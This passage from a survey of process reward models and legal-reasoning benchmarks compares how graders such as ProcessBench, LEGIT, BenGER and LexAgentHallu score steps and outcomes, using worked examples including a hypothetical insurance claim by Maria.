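Many graders are process reward models, which are trained to score each step, often between 0 and 1. Developers use them to choose among several solutions to one problem. One common rule multiplies the step scores. If every step of a sound chain scores 0.9, the product is 0.73 for three steps, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten, so the rule favors short chains. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a chain of n steps, stays at 0.9.

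*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026; a different Zheng from the one behind ProcessBench) measured how much this matters. Each mathematical problem had 32 solutions. The test deleted a step from one solution, rescored it and put it back among the others. The shortened solution became the top choice more often with the product than with the geometric mean, for all 14 combinations of reward model and problem set. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, but was only one or two points for the newest reward model.

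The choice of rule hardly affected accuracy on final answers. With that newest model, both rules selected a right answer on 447 of 500 school problems, even though they selected different solutions on 121 of them. Developers usually compare rules by this kind of accuracy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) cites an early finding that the minimum and the product perform about equally well. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but chose the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. That choice depended on what the score should mean, which accuracy on answers could not have determined.

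Length can also inflate the step scores themselves, because some reward models favor wordy steps whatever their content. Averaging can't fix this, and neither can any other rule for combining the scores. *CoLD* (2025) estimates the part of each score that comes from length and subtracts it.

### Benchmarks for the graders

Early methods scored chains automatically. ROSCOE (2022) compared the meaning of a chain's steps with other text, including reference solutions, and ReCEval (2023) scored steps for correctness and new information. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues instead had people label the steps of mathematical solutions and trained a reward model on the labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, led many others to build process reward models, which researchers then needed ways to test.

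| Benchmark | Material | Task | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (2024) | 3,400 solutions by 12 open models | Find the first error, or report none | 87.9 (o1-mini) |
| PRMBench (2025) | 6,216 solutions, most with errors that GPT-4o inserted | Judge every step, across nine categories | 68.8 (o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking) |
| Hard2Verify (2025) | 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge every step | 85.8 (GPT-5) |
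| The same | The same | Judge the whole solution | 89.5 (GPT-5) |
| The same | The same | Find the first error | 69.7 (GPT-5) |

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify report the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on correct items and on faulty ones. A grader that accepts everything gets 0, which is a useful safeguard because weak graders tend to accept too much. In PRMBench, the reward model ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the good steps and caught only 21.2% of the bad ones. The ordinary average of those figures is 58, but their harmonic mean is 35.

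ProcessBench also found errors in the reasoning behind 3.5% of right answers on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rise with difficulty is more informative than the exact rates. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on the first error, which led them to discard about 30%. Graders may do worse on solutions that experts disagree about.

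*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the faults that matter most in law among its error categories. One is an inapplicable premise, meaning a theory that is valid elsewhere but not in the case at hand. The other is a missing condition or assumption. The 14 open reward models tested averaged 56.3 and 54.4 on these two faults, and 50.5 on spotting redundant steps, where random guessing gets about 50. People averaged 83.8 across all the categories. GPT-4o inserted the errors, so they may differ from the ones models make naturally.

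Hard2Verify uses natural errors in difficult proofs, and labeling its 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. Under its strict standard, counting the share of correct steps gives a very different result from requiring every step to be correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions had no faulty step. Grading was also much harder than in ProcessBench. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench and 37.3 in Hard2Verify.

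Newer results are better, but graders still make many mistakes. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when it also had to give the right reason and location, so it rejected some proofs without correctly identifying the error. On a small set of research-level proofs, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified when it used the module method of Barkallah and colleagues, and 54% when it read each proof whole. About three quarters of its objections were genuine with either method. Small open graders remain weak on hard proofs. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports a score of 72.3 on ProcessBench for an improved 8-billion-parameter model, but 33.4 on Hard2Verify for a version that reasons before answering.

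### LegalReasoner: the outcome inside the process score

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts process reward models to predict court decisions. Its dataset contains 58,130 Hong Kong judgments from 1900 to 2023, selected because they had a clear claim, dispute and result. GPT-4 extracted the facts, the disputed points, the court's reasoning and the decision from the judgments. The system identifies the disputed points in a case, reasons step by step, and uses a trained "verifier" to score each step. If a step fails, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and tries to correct the step, for example by looking up the statute.

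To train the verifier, Shi and colleagues gave each example step three marks. Correctness measures whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic, and progressiveness measures whether it moves the argument toward a judgment. GPT-4 assigned both. Potential comes from having a model complete the argument many times from that step onward:

potential = completions that reach the court's decision / all completions

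A step's score is the lowest of its three marks, and a score below 0.5 counts as an error. Shi and colleagues chose the minimum because an average could give a high score to a step that was wrong or useless.

Potential is an outcome score for a single step, and it can be higher for a false premise than for a true one. Suppose a court has rejected Maria's claim, and a model completes the argument ten times after each of two possible steps. After the false step that the insurer never waived the deadline, all ten completions reject the claim, so the potential is 1. After the true step that the insurer waived it, six completions overlook the exclusion for slow leaks and allow the claim, so the potential is 0.4 and the true step counts as an error.

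Taking the minimum stops a high potential from raising the score of a false step that GPT-4 has marked as incorrect, but a true step with a low potential still gets a low score. The correctness marks also depend partly on the outcome, because GPT-4 made them by comparing each step with the court's reasoning and decision. The finished verifier doesn't see the decision in a new case, but it was trained to imitate these marks.

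In work on mathematics, Zheng and colleagues point out that labels of this kind depend on the model that writes the completions, and that models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on labels from completions averaged 31.5, while one trained on human labels averaged 56.5. The two also started from different base models, which may explain part of the gap. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on automatic labels was also very poor at locating errors.

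Potential was still useful in LegalReasoner. Shi and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand, and the verifier agreed with 85.7% of the labels. Agreement fell to 83.2% without progressiveness, 80.6% without correctness and 78.3% without potential. With 160 steps, each figure is uncertain by about five or six points, so the order of the three criteria could be due to chance.

The main results measure whether LegalReasoner reached the same outcome as the court. It did so in 80.3% of the Hong Kong cases, compared with 74.5% when Shi and colleagues removed checking and correction. Replacing the trained verifier with a general language model gave 78.1%, so most of the improvement did not require the special training. In one case, a woman slipped in a train station and sued the operator. The system first applied strict liability, under which the operator could be liable even if it had not been careless.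 After looking up the ordinance, it switched to the correct standard of reasonable care and rejected the claim, as the court had. Potential is good at catching errors of law like this one, which make the wrong result more likely. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the verifier catches errors that make the right result more likely.

### LexReward: four criteria and no reference answer

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, score Chinese legal responses without showing the grader a reference answer. They grade writing style, legal content and the reasoning chain separately. The chain score is the average of four criteria:

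- Order: premises come before the conclusions that depend on them.
- Completeness: no essential step is missing.
- Correctness: each step does its proper job and has support.
- Non-redundancy: steps do not repeat or contradict each other without reason.

If a task prescribes the steps, a program checks them. Otherwise, an LLM judge lists the defects and the steps where they occur. Each criterion is marked based on these defects, so extra good steps don't offset a bad one, as they would if the score were a mean over steps. But averaging over criteria can still hide a serious fault. If Maria's chain got 0 for correctness and 1 for each of the other three criteria, it would score 0.75, the same as a sound argument that got 0 only for repetition.

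The chain might still be marked correct despite the false premise. The judge is instructed to check whether facts or legal grounds in the source text support each inference, and whether each step's label summarizes that text accurately. The instructions don't require the judge to check the law against a statute book. "The insurer never waived the deadline" does support "her claim is too late", so a judge who followed the instructions literally could pass both.

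Cai and colleagues tested the chain score by using it to choose among five models' responses to Chinese tort cases (claims for harm such as injury). GPT-4o then graded the chosen responses on seven aspects, from identifying the parties to the judgment.

| How the response was chosen | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Average of the five models | 45.4 |
| Completeness alone | 47.4 |
| All four criteria | 47.8 |
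| A general-purpose reward model | 50.2 |
| A reward model trained on the four criteria | 50.5 |

The criteria help to find better responses, but completeness accounts for most of the gain, and the specialized reward model barely beats the general one. A second test used the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its overall grade was 56.4, compared with 55.3 after training that rewarded only the outcome and 53.6 before any training. Its grade for the judgment rose from 26.5 to 38.5, but its grade for the statutes it relied on fell from 42.1 to 39.6. Cai and colleagues do not report how well the chain scores agree with lawyers' opinions, and they tested only Chinese-language material.

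### Before trusting a process score

A process score should separate sound chains from faulty ones among responses that all have the right answer. Otherwise it may only be predicting whether the answer is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 chains, 600 are sound, 200 are right by luck and 200 are wrong. Suppose a score gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. In random pairs of one sound and one faulty chain, with ties broken by a coin toss, this score picks the sound chain 75% of the time. When both chains have the right answer, it picks the sound one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

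Choosing solutions with right final answers is a poor substitute for this test. Song and colleagues compared seven reward models and found almost no relation between how well the models judged steps and how often they picked a right answer from eight attempts. The models' success at picking answers varied by less than three points. Such a narrow range makes a relation hard to detect, but it also means that this measure hardly separates good graders from bad. ProcessBench could support a better test because it contains 1,700 solutions with right answers, of which the experts found 1,179 sound and 521 faulty. Neither LegalReasoner nor LexReward reports a comparable test on chains of legal reasoning.

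A developer can test a scoring method by adding true but useless sentences to a faulty chain and by deleting a necessary step from a sound one. Neither change should raise the score. Taking the mean of the step scores fails the first test because the added true sentences pull the mean up. Taking the product can fail the second because removing a step scored below 1 raises the product. Some of the added sentences should state new but irrelevant facts, such as Maria's two earlier claims, because LexReward's criteria penalize repetition and these facts would not count as repetition.

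## Rubrics built from the structure of legal argument

A court judgment can supply most of a rubric for its own case, because it records what each side argued and how the court ruled on each point. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) uses 24,406 Korean judgments this way to build a benchmark called LEGIT. A model reads the facts of a case and what the plaintiff is asking for, predicts the court's order and explains its prediction. The grader then looks in the explanation for each issue from the judgment, so there is no need to divide the model's text into steps.

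### A judgment as a tree of issues

In one of the cases, an insured person died with a rice cake in their mouth, and the beneficiaries sued the insurer for 54 million won. The policy covered deaths from accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. Paramedics had noted signs of choking, which would count as an external cause. But the post-mortem report left the cause of death undetermined, and a former husband testified that the deceased drank often and had fainted several times. The court dismissed the claim. LEGIT represents the judgment like this:

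| Place in the tree | Question | Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Must the insurer pay 54 million won? | No, claim dismissed |
| 1 | Do the beneficiaries have a right to the insurance money? | No |
| 1.1 | Was the death sudden and fortuitous? | Yes |
| 1.2 | Did the insured person choke to death? | Not proved |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted the facts and the trees from the judgments. Lee and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand but not the 24,106 training cases. The median case has seven issues. All the judgments come from district courts and concern civil or administrative law. The researchers removed cases in which judges have discretion over the court's order, such as claims for pain and suffering, so that each remaining case would have one right order.

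If a case has N issues below the root, a response scores

The rubric awards 5 points if the order is right, up to 2 points in proportion to the share of the N issues covered, and up to 3 points in proportion to the share both covered and decided as the court did.

The second term measures issue coverage and the third measures issue correctness. Suppose a case has four issues, and a response predicts the right order, covers three issues and decides two of them correctly. It scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.0. The next table compares this response with others in the same case.

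| Response | Order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, three issues covered, two right | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Right order, all four issues covered, all wrong | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Right order, no issue covered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Wrong order, all four issues right | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |

The last two responses get the same score, although one gives no reasons and the other agrees with the court on every issue. A response can get every issue right and the order wrong, as in the last row, because an order to pay money counts as right only if details such as the amount and the date from which interest runs are also right. The response could therefore lose five points for a wrong date alone.

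Lee and colleagues give half the points for predicting the order because that is the basic aim of the task. Correctness earns more than coverage because a model can mention an issue without finding and applying the grounds needed to decide it.

### How errors spread

The twelve models scored within a narrow range on the ten-point scale, from 4.02 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to 5.71 for GPT-4.1. Five of them scored below 5.0, the average that a list of correct orders with no reasoning would receive. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

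Responses to the rice cake case contained two kinds of error. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean model, did not break the question down into the conditions for an insured accident. It reasoned that an undetermined cause of death can generally count as an accident and concluded that the insurer had to pay. Lee and colleagues call this a decomposition error. OpenAI's o3 addressed all the issues but accepted, based on the paramedics' notes, that the person had choked. This deduction error changed its answers to issue 1 and the root.

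To see how common this is, the researchers checked whether a response's conclusions on the higher issues it covered matched the court's.

| Model | No sub-issue covered | At least one covered sub-issue wrong | All covered sub-issues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 34% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 29% | 91% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 46% | 21% | 88% |

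All four models did worse after a wrong finding on a sub-issue than after ignoring the sub-issues. Case difficulty may explain some of this, since a hard case makes errors more likely at every level. The models still reached the right conclusion in 21% to 34% of the cases where they got a sub-issue wrong (middle column). Some of those mistakes will have been harmless because another ground was enough to support the conclusion.

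### Training on the score

Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. They also tried skipping this training and instead giving the model the statutes and precedents that the court had cited. The last column of the table is estimated from the published scores.

| Gemma-3-4B | Order (of 5) | Coverage (of 2) | Correctness (of 3) | Total | Covered issues decided correctly |
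|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 | 56% |
| With the court's citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 | 57% |
| Trained on the LEGIT score | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 | 70% |

After training, the model took up fewer issues (lower coverage) but decided more of them as the court had (higher correctness). The citations helped the model find more issues but hardly improved its decisions on them.

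Almost all of the 0.79-point gain from training came from predicting more orders correctly. Coverage and correctness together rose only from 2.19 to 2.20 out of 5. Someone who saw only the total might mistake the gain for a general improvement in legal reasoning.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stick to straightforward issues because a mistake on a subtle one can make the conclusions above it wrong. The scoring weights encourage this. In a case with seven issues, mentioning an issue but deciding it wrongly earns 0.29 points, while the right order earns 5. Dropping the issue therefore raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a right order by more than about six percentage points. A lawyer preparing for trial would probably still want to know about the subtle issue.

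Scoring the issues still seems to have helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) also trained the model on the order alone. That model scored 4.31 overall, compared with 4.77 for the model trained on the full score, and it got fewer orders right despite being trained only on them. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, on one small model, so the difference could partly be chance.

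### German exams

German law students learn to write opinions that put the conclusion last. They state the rule to be tested, define its terms, apply them to the facts and give the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark built around this form, with 596 exam cases and 531 short questions that call for a yes or no with reasons.

In the exam cases, the result is worth 20 of the 100 points. Knowledge of the law and application to the facts are worth 15 each. Finding the issues, choosing the right legal basis, covering the difficult parts in enough depth and following the method are worth 10 each, as is presentation. The grader has a reference solution but must give comparable points to a defensible alternative. It also must not penalize the same error twice, so it judges later steps as if the student's earlier conclusion were correct.

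The outcome carries more weight in the short questions, where it is worth 40 of the 100 points. A wrong yes-or-no answer also "substantially limits the maximum score", though the instructions don't specify by how much.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 61.8 points, on the 581 exam cases from a law journal, and would have passed 83% of them. On the 15 cases written for the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 69.3. People, most of them law students, averaged 50.0 on those cases without AI and 65.7 with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also led on the short questions, scoring 83.2 points and giving the correct yes-or-no answer 83% of the time.

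The weaker open models often wrote well-organized opinions that argued from the wrong rules, which is the inapplicable premise error extended to a whole essay. The strongest models more often wrote long opinions that lacked depth. Nagl and colleagues found that opinions rarely combined a right result with a flawed application of the law. However, a single LLM judge with access to the reference solution scored both the result and the reasoning, so a right result may have raised the score for the reasoning.

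### When the order of steps counts

LEGIT's scoring does not depend on the order in which a response discusses the issues. *PLawBench*, released in January 2026, requires some points to be made in a set order. One of its questions concerns the copyright in images that a designer made by writing prompts. A response must establish that copyright protects the images before it considers whether anyone infringed that copyright, because without protection there is nothing to infringe. Another question asks whether a lawsuit meets the four conditions for filing, which a response may address in any order because none depends on the others.

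Reasoning scores were lower on questions with a required order, by more than six to eight percentage points for some of the top models. The benchmark paper attributes this to fragile reasoning. The scoring rule could also explain part of the drop, since a response that makes every point but in the wrong order loses marks it would keep on other questions. For example, a writer may discuss infringement before protection and still understand that infringement depends on protection.

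The benchmark has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items, all based on Chinese law. GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 69.7%. On the 750 questions that ask for a case analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 68.0%. It earned 84% of the points for facts but only 54% of the points for citing the right statutes.

In one example, a couple divorced on paper to qualify for buying a home, went on living together and then disputed a lottery prize. A response correctly concluded that each owned half the prize. A judge scoring without the rubric gave it 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, it got all 10 points for the conclusion but only 49 in total, because it left out the reason for the divorce, part of the analysis and most of the required statutes.

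Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, broke legal decisions into much smaller pieces. Their benchmark, MSLR, contains 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts designed a template based on IRAC, and people and language models together filled in an average of 43 fields per decision, such as dates, amounts and descriptions of what someone knew. The main score is

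IRAC Recall = average over cases of (fields that the response matches / fields in the reference).

Every field has the same weight, so a conclusion counts as much as a date. The order of the fields doesn't affect the score, and neither do false additions. With a standard prompt, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall, 72.5%.

Yu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 grade each response for completeness and logic. It gave its own responses 94.8%, the highest score of any model with the standard prompt, though their recall was only 65.8%. It gave o1-mini 69.7%. The researchers interpret such gaps as a sign that the reasoning looks coherent but misses the steps experts would take. Another possible explanation for the top score is that the judge favored its own responses. A good but unconventional argument would also have low recall.

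Telling the models to follow the experts' order had mixed effects. GPT-4o's recall rose by 5.7 points, but recall fell for two reasoning models, by 7.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.2 for QwQ-32B. Legal experts who read the responses found that the prescribed order had led some reasoning models to misapply provisions and invent analysis. It may therefore be reasonable to grade whether an argument follows the experts' order, but unhelpful to tell models to follow it.

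### Exam questions and general rubrics

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, ICLR 2026) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 law exams. Some are multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options, which changes how easily a model can guess right. The open questions come with a reference answer and guidance on the kind of reasoning expected, such as finding the issue or applying the rule, so a grader can check the reasoning even when the final answer is right. Models struggled most with open questions that required several structured steps.

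PRBench (2025) covers professional work more broadly. According to PLawBench's survey of the field, PRBench has 1,100 tasks, 500 of them legal, and 19,356 weighted criteria written by experts, or about 18 per task. PLawBench, a competing benchmark, argues that PRBench's general scoring framework does not suit the way lawyers reason.

The next table compares the benchmarks whose treatment of the outcome can be expressed in numbers. The best scores can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things.

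| Benchmark | Date | Share of points for the outcome | Does order count? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGIT | July 2026 | 50% | No | 5.71 of 10 |
| BenGER, exam cases | May 2026 | 20% | As part of method | 61.8 of 100 (published cases) |
| BenGER, short questions | May 2026 | 40%, plus a limit if wrong | No | 83.2 of 100 |
| PLawBench | January 2026 | 12.5% in the lottery example | For some points | 69.7% |
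| MSLR | November 2025 | The same as any other field | No | 72.5% |

### Fuller reasoning without better predictions

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026) graded the reasoning and the outcome separately in its freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's reasoning in such cases follows four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the person's freedom of expression?
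2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, and so proportionate to that aim?

The study tested GPT 5.4 with three different prompts. For 22 of the study's cases, three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's and rated how comprehensively it dealt with each step, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step.

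| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the steps | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| Steps described by a legal expert | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
| Steps that the model derived from the court's own guide | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |

The expert's description led to more comprehensive reasoning but not to more accurate predictions. Accuracy differed by a single case, and a program that always answered "violation" would also have got 17 right. The sample is too small and lopsided to rule out that better reasoning improves predictions, but it does show that graders could see a difference in reasoning that barely affected accuracy.

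The model included nearly all four steps even when the prompt didn't mention them, so a rubric that only checked whether the steps were there would have given the prompts nearly the same scores. The expert's prompt produced the shortest answers, averaging 963 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 1,341 for the prompt that didn't describe the steps, so length doesn't explain the higher ratings.

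### How much the outcome should count

The weights can determine which of two responses scores higher. In a hypothetical case with four issues, response A gives the right order but mentions only one issue, which it decides correctly. Response B gives the wrong order but covers all four issues and decides three correctly. Under LEGIT's weights, A scores 6.25 and B scores 4.25. If the order were worth 2 points instead of 5, and coverage and correctness shared the other 8 in the same proportion, A would score 4.0 and B would score 6.8.

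Weighting the outcome heavily can hide bad reasoning, as in the response that earns 7.0 points for a right order after deciding every issue wrongly. It can also hide what has improved, as in the training experiment. If the outcome has little weight, a useless answer can still score well. A solution to a BenGER exam case could lose all 20 points for the result and still get 80, which converts to 13 on the German scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. That may be fair to a student, since the exam tests whether they can reason, but an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim needs the right conclusion.

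LEGIT also gives points for mentioning an issue even if the response gets it wrong, and changing the weight of the outcome doesn't fix this. Suppose a court rejects Maria's claim after finding that the insurer had waived the deadline but that her policy doesn't cover slow leaks, so the tree has two issues. A response that discusses only the leak and rejects the claim for that reason is sound, and it scores 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5. If it falsely adds that the insurer never waived the deadline, it gains a point for covering the second issue and scores 8.5. BenGER's instructions guard against part of this by giving no points for keywords without definition or application, but LEGIT's grader has no such rule.

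The benchmarks also differ in how many times they deduct points for the same mistake. When o3 wrongly accepted that the insured person had choked, it lost LEGIT's correctness points for that issue and the one above it, as well as all five points for the order, so it could score at most 3 out of 10. Under BenGER's rule, a grader would deduct points for the finding about choking and then check whether the rest followed from it. That makes it easier to see where the reasoning failed, but LEGIT's total more closely reflects the harm to a client who relied on the answer.

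A benchmark could publish the outcome score and the issue scores separately instead of choosing a single weight. It could also report how many responses reached the right order but decided at least one issue wrongly, which would directly measure right answers reached on faulty grounds. Lee and colleagues report that responses with better issue scores also tend to get the order right, but that correlation doesn't show how many of the right orders came with a wrongly decided issue.

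### The court's opinion as a standard

Using the court's opinion as the standard has practical advantages. Both sides had a reason to raise every argument that might help them, and a judge with authority over the case ruled on those arguments. A lawyer also has to anticipate what the other side will argue, so it is useful to know whether a model can do the same. Because courts publish or sell their judgments, researchers can make thousands of rubrics without paying experts to write each one.

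But a judgment records only one way of reasoning through a case. If the court that rejected Maria's claim had discussed only the slow leak, a model would get no credit for correctly explaining the waiver. A model would also lose marks if the court had decided both points and the model relied on only one, even though that one was enough to reject the claim. Lawyers agree closely on whether a response matches the court's view of an issue, but that doesn't show that a different view is wrong.

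Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding cases in which the judge has discretion over the order, but judges still have to weigh evidence in the remaining cases. In the rice cake case, there were signs of choking but also a history of fainting. Another judge might have found choking proved, and o3 would then have been right. The trees also include arguments that nobody could be expected to predict. In a sample of 306 issues from the training cases, 5.2% were claims that the judges had rejected because they had no evidence at all behind them.

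The facts given to the model also favor the court's reasoning. In LEGIT they come from the judgment itself, which contains what the court chose to record. In the human rights study, GPT 5.4 received the court's summary of the facts and a list of the precedents the court went on to cite, neither of which a lawyer has when starting a case. The study acknowledges that a prediction can differ from the court's decision because a case is ambiguous, and partly for this reason it treats the reasoning as more important than the prediction. But it still grades that reasoning against the court's assessment.

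BenGER gives credit for defensible alternatives, and RGDT-Bench allows more than one reference warrant for a case. Writing out several lines of argument in advance takes expert time and may still miss a good one. Leaving the decision to the grader takes less preparation, but the grader must then recognize a sound argument that the reference solution doesn't contain. Nagl and colleagues found that this was one of the situations in which their LLM judge and the human graders were most likely to disagree.

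## Checking procedure, facts and citations

A grader can check some parts of a legal argument without relying on a court's view of the case. The grader can look up time limits in the statute and dates in the file, and confirm that a cited article exists. Each check soon requires a judgment about the law, even though it looks mechanical.

*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether, under Chinese law, a man can reclaim the child support he has paid if he finds out that he is not the child's father. The answer is yes, and the question can serve as a worked case with hypothetical details added. Chen learns from a DNA test on March 1, 2022 that he is not the father. On June 10, 2024, he writes to his former wife and asks for the money back. She refuses, and he sues her on September 1, 2025.

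China's Civil Code allows three years for most claims, starting when the claimant knows about the loss and who is responsible for it. Chen's time would have run out on March 1, 2025, but a demand for payment restarts the three-year period, so he is not too late. The next table shows how a model could make a mistake about procedure, facts or citations and still conclude that Chen can recover the money.

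| Part of the argument | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Claims about child support have no time limit. | The exemption covers claims to receive support, not claims to get it back. |
| Facts | Chen saw the test result in 2023, so three years have not passed. | The file says March 2022. |
| Citation | Article 1300 of the Civil Code gives Chen this right. | The Code has only 1,260 articles. |

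The child support exemption is a real rule that doesn't apply here, so a model that relies on it has used an inapplicable premise. The wrong date and the invented article are false premises.

### Time limits, steps and dismissals

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Agents here are models that can search for statutes and cases before they answer. The paper uses "hallucination" for 27 kinds of error, including ordinary mistakes about the law. Five of the 27 concern legal procedure.

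| Error | Example | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A basic-level court hears a claim above its financial limit. | A higher court hears it. |
| Period | Most civil claims expire after two years. | They expire after three. |
| Step | A party must sue before asking a court to freeze property. | A party can ask before suing. |
| Type of decision | The court dismisses the claim because it has no jurisdiction. | It dismisses the action. |
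| Appeal or other remedy | A person sues at once when the law requires an administrative review first. | The review comes first. |

A program can add three years to a date, but someone first has to choose the rule, the starting date and any event that restarts the three-year period. In Chen's case, a program that counted from the date of the DNA test would wrongly calculate that he was six months late.

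The order of steps raises a similar problem, because the law requires a set order for some steps but not for others. If a checker's list puts the lawsuit before the property freeze, the checker would fail a model that correctly advised Chen to have his former wife's account frozen before suing.

Whether a court dismisses an action or a claim depends on why the claimant lost. A court dismisses an action when it cannot hear the case, for example because it lacks jurisdiction. The claimant can usually sue again once the defect is gone. A court dismisses a claim when it has heard the case and the claimant is not entitled to what they asked for, which normally ends the matter. If Chen had sued too late and his former wife had objected, the court would have dismissed his claim, because lateness does not remove the court's power to hear the case. A score that records only whether Chen won would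 miss a model's mistake about which kind of dismissal applies.

The appeal period also depends on the type of dismissal. Under Chinese law, a party has 15 days to appeal a judgment dismissing a claim, but only 10 days to appeal a ruling dismissing an action. Zhou and colleagues list "10 days" as an example of a wrong appeal period. It is wrong for a judgment, but a checker that only looked for "15 days" would reject a correct statement about a ruling.

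One misunderstanding can therefore produce several errors. Zhou and colleagues found that errors about periods and errors about remedies appeared together 2.8 times as often as they would if independent. The figure for errors about steps and errors about the type of decision was 2.6.

### How many right answers contained an error

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 systems, each combining a model, such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a working method. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the verified answer to write a checklist of possible errors, which legal experts then corrected. An LLM judge read the system's reasoning, searches and answer, and decided which of the listed errors were present. On questions with fixed answers, an average of 68% of the right answers came with at least one error of law or fact. The rate ranged from 61% to 78% across the systems.

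The choice of questions pushes this rate up. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had failed it in all 24 of their attempts. When few chains of reasoning are sound, luck accounts for a larger share of the right answers. With four options, the formula for lucky answers implies that 14% of right answers come from faulty reasoning if 60% of chains are sound, and 69% if only 10% are.

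A long checklist raises the rate too, since a single false alarm counts against a response. The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with each other on 95.1%. The published agreement figure doesn't show how many disagreements were false alarms. The 68% is best read as a rate for unusually hard questions under a strict standard, and it may be too high even for those.

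### Better outcomes with worse procedure

Yang and colleagues measured outcome and process separately in simulated legal proceedings. They used J1-EVAL, a set of 508 scenarios in which an agent advises members of the public, drafts documents for a client or presides over a trial, while another model plays everyone else. *Ready Jurist One* (2026), which introduced J1-EVAL, tested 17 agents and found that many knew the law well but struggled to carry out procedures. The best scored below 60% overall.

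The process score for a document measures whether the required parts are present and in order. For a trial, it averages the share of stages the agent completed and the share of mandatory actions it took. A civil trial has five stages: preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision. The outcome scores below measure the document's content, the accuracy of the civil judgment, or the accuracy of the criminal charge.

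All results in the table come from Qwen3-32B, an open model. In direct reasoning, the model used only what it had learned in training. The middle column averages three methods that let it search for outside material, either as it reasoned or according to a plan.

| Task | Score | Direct reasoning | With searching | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint | Process | 71.4 | 52.2 | 87.7 |
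| | Outcome | 66.4 | 66.3 | 75.6 |
| Drafting a defense | Process | 30.8 | 41.3 | 81.4 |
| | Outcome | 51.0 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| Civil trial | Process | 42.5 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| | Outcome | 16.7 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| Criminal trial | Process | 33.7 | 24.1 | 41.5 |
| | Outcome | 69.6 | 76.8 | 84.1 |

In both kinds of trial, searching improved the outcome but lowered the process score compared with direct reasoning. The difference was clearest in criminal trials, where the accuracy of the charge rose by about seven points and the procedure score fell by almost ten. Searching also made complaints less complete or less well ordered without improving their content, but it improved defense documents on both scores.

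Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to unverified material. Long search results may instead have crowded out the instructions for running a hearing, whether or not the material was accurate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that someone who compared the methods only by their outcomes in court would have picked one that skipped more of the required procedure.

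LawThinker, the system Yang and colleagues built, runs a check after every search. The same model, given a separate prompt, examines whether the legal text is accurate, whether it applies to the facts and whether its use follows the required procedure. LawThinker had the best score in every row of the table. Part of the gain comes from its tool for checking a document's format, because the process score for documents measures format.

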